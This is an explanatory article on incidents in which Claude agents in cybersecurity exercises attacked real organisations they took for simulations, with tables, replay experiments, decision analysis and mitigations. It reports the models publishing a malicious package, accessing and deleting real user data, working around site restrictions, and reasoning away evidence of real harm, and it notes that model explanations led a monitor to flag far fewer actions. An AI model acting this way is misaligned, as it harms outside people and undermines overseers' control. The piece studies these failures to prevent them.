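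Whether a call is harmless depends on the system behind it. BLACKSWAN classifies calls by their technical type and lets an agent make up to 50 data requests before it approves a single change. This is safe in AppWorld's simulated apps, but in a mailbox that sends read receipts, the agent could alert several people while checking whether to write to one of them.

Zhang suggests that designers could describe such consequences next to each tool, because reminders on individual records worked better than a general one. Zhang did not test this on real tools, and similar hints in the tools' documentation had no measurable effect in an earlier tool-calling benchmark that Zhang cites.

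## AI models that took real systems for a simulation

An agent can know exactly what a tool does and still be wrong about whether the system it is acting on is real. A command that harmlessly deletes an account in a simulated company may permanently destroy someone's data in a real one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines four incidents in which Claude entered real organisations' systems during exercises with invented targets.

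In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the exercise to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let Claude reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises, knew this. To measure what Claude could do, they ran it without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

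The hidden state was whether a system Claude had reached was real. Claude's task was to attack invented systems, but attacking a real one could harm people outside the test.

| Model | What it did | What it took the systems for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and Claude entered one company's database | A simulation | Time ran out |
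| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | A copy of the internet | Claude recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and deleted a real company's user data | A real company taking part in the exercise | Claude lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed settings on an outside machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | The computing budget ran out |

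The Opus 4.7 row describes the most aggressive of four runs against the same company. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

### How the models weighed the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 had good reason to expect a simulation at first, because the prompt described one and such exercises often include realistic details. But it soon found well-known internet domains and a sign-up check that, it wrote, "smells like the REAL internet". It recognised that publishing its package in the real repository would be an unacceptable attack, then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. When outside security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

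The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could read this evidence correctly by showing the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only 1%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model often didn't raise it. But the original attributed 72% of the results to the simulation, so its failure to raise the question explains only part of the difference.

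An agent that strongly believes it is in a simulation should still take into account signs that the system is real. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation. The agent then sees seven independent signs, each twice as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation. The probability that the system is real is now about 56%.

The calculation fails if the agent thinks it may be inside a perfect copy of the internet, since a perfect copy would produce all these signs. The internal research model came to think this after testing its surroundings at length. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had put the figure at 31%. No observation can refute the idea of a perfect copy, but building one would be extremely difficult, so the model should have considered it very unlikely from the start.

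The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share was close to zero, although there was more evidence that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, which it considered biased reasoning, and had recklessly risked harm to complete a task. It found no attempt to conceal their actions in these four cases and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This assessment does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

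### Questions that would have done no harm

Opus 4.7 could have considered who had authorised the attack. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part, because its name nearly matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. When researchers asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted it, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission. Without prompting, it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

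Stating the exercise's limits could also stop an attack. The original prompts did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. When the researchers inserted such a limit just before a harmful action by Mythos 5, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with only 40% when they inserted it three turns earlier.

The models also lacked a reliable way to end their tasks. They worked for 10 to 34 hours with no person involved, so nobody could answer their questions. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but an error in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried seven more times and eventually attacked an outside system. The research model also lost its target, which the test environment shut down after 24 hours. When the researchers replayed the run from that point and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty,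 it did so within four turns every time.

### Why a small chance is enough

An example with invented numbers shows when an agent should ask whether a repository is real before publishing a package to it. Asking causes a delay, which counts as a harm of 2. If the repository is real, publishing the package and continuing the attack causes a harm of 5,000. Of this, 4,000 comes from the publication itself, because outsiders install the package before anyone can withdraw it. If the repository is simulated, publishing does no harm. The table gives the expected harm, assuming the agent gets a correct answer when it asks.

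| Chance that the repository is real | Publish and continue | Publish, then stop if it proves real | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 200 | 2 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |

Asking is better than publishing and continuing whenever the chance that the target is real is above 2/5,000, or 0.04%. In one test, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2% or less" and carried on. By this threshold, either estimate would have been a reason to stop. Across all the cases where the model had admitted that real harm was possible and was then asked why it was proceeding, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

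Publishing the package to see what happens is a poor test because publishing already commits the agent. In the example, stopping afterwards prevents only a fifth of the harm, and only if the agent interprets the result correctly. Mythos 5 saw real systems install its package but learned nothing from it, so it would not have prevented even that fifth.

The testers might have answered wrongly, since they also believed that the environment had no internet access. If they wrongly confirmed a simulation half the time, asking would have an expected loss of 27 at a 1% chance that the systems were real, which is still less than the expected loss from publishing. An agent could make a wrong answer less likely by describing its evidence and the action it wants to take. If nobody can answer, and abandoning the exercise means a loss of, say, 20, abandoning it would still be the best choice at 1%.

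### Was the estimate wrong, or did it not matter?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, mainly blamed a wrong estimate caused by the false prompt. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Google gave a similar explanation for a test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini entered the systems of three companies that it mistook for authorised targets, and stopped after determining that they were real. Google did not consider this misalignment.

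If a wrong estimate is the whole explanation, the remedy is to give models accurate information and teach them to recognise real systems. Some later experiments support this view. When told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Adding weaker evidence that the system was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing, raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as without the added evidence. This suggests that a better estimate of whether the system was real would not have been enough to stop it from publishing. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its first account had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

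Anthropic also looked in the models' internal activity for signs of doubt about what they wrote. Tools that translate this activity into words found indications of a real environment in 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

Opus 4.7 had correctly estimated that the company was real. Adding a record showing that the company was long established barely changed how often the model accessed its system. A notice that access was not permitted reduced access from about 69% of replays to 23%, and the remaining access was mostly viewing data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced access to zero. The remedy for this model is to make permission explicit and train it to check whether it has permission before acting.

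Monitors also have to account for biased reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's explanations, but only about 1% when it could, because the explanations led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Training that favours finishing the task

A model may also keep going because training has rewarded it for completing tasks. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some tasks it could not complete legitimately, and on these it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second had no such practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers removing the practice tasks a mistake.

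A later experiment supports that judgement. A version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic did not report the separate effect of penalising questions, so it is unclear whether this penalty contributed to the incidents.

Training tasks that reward cheating could also make models more reckless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In a simulation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the released models tested did. However, biased reasoning did not become more common during Mythos 5's training, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

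Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases outside the capture-the-flag exercises. Claude often worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

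If training is the cause, companies need to remove tasks that reward cheating, and they need to reward models for stopping when they cannot finish legitimately. Anthropic is expanding its training on impossible tasks, and has fixed or removed many of the simulated tasks in which models took reckless actions.

### The testers' own error

None of the four incidents would have happened if the testers had sealed the environment as intended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company usually checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real organisation, but one of its invented names matched a real domain. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a testing partner's error gave Meta's model unintended internet access.

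The companies responded by changing how they run tests. Google worked with its testing partner to adjust their procedures. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. Anthropic also has a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model has been told it has no access and then finds a working connection, it has to guess what the testers intended. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether the connection is real or simulated, so the model does not need to work out which it is. But an instruction given at the start of a long run may lose its effect, as the reminders to Mythos 5 did after only a few turns.

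Testing whether newer models would behave better is difficult. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. When the researchers replayed moments from the real incidents, Mythos 5.1 usually held back. Opus 5 held back less consistently, and it almost always continued when the replay started at the point where the research model had begun to attack outside systems.
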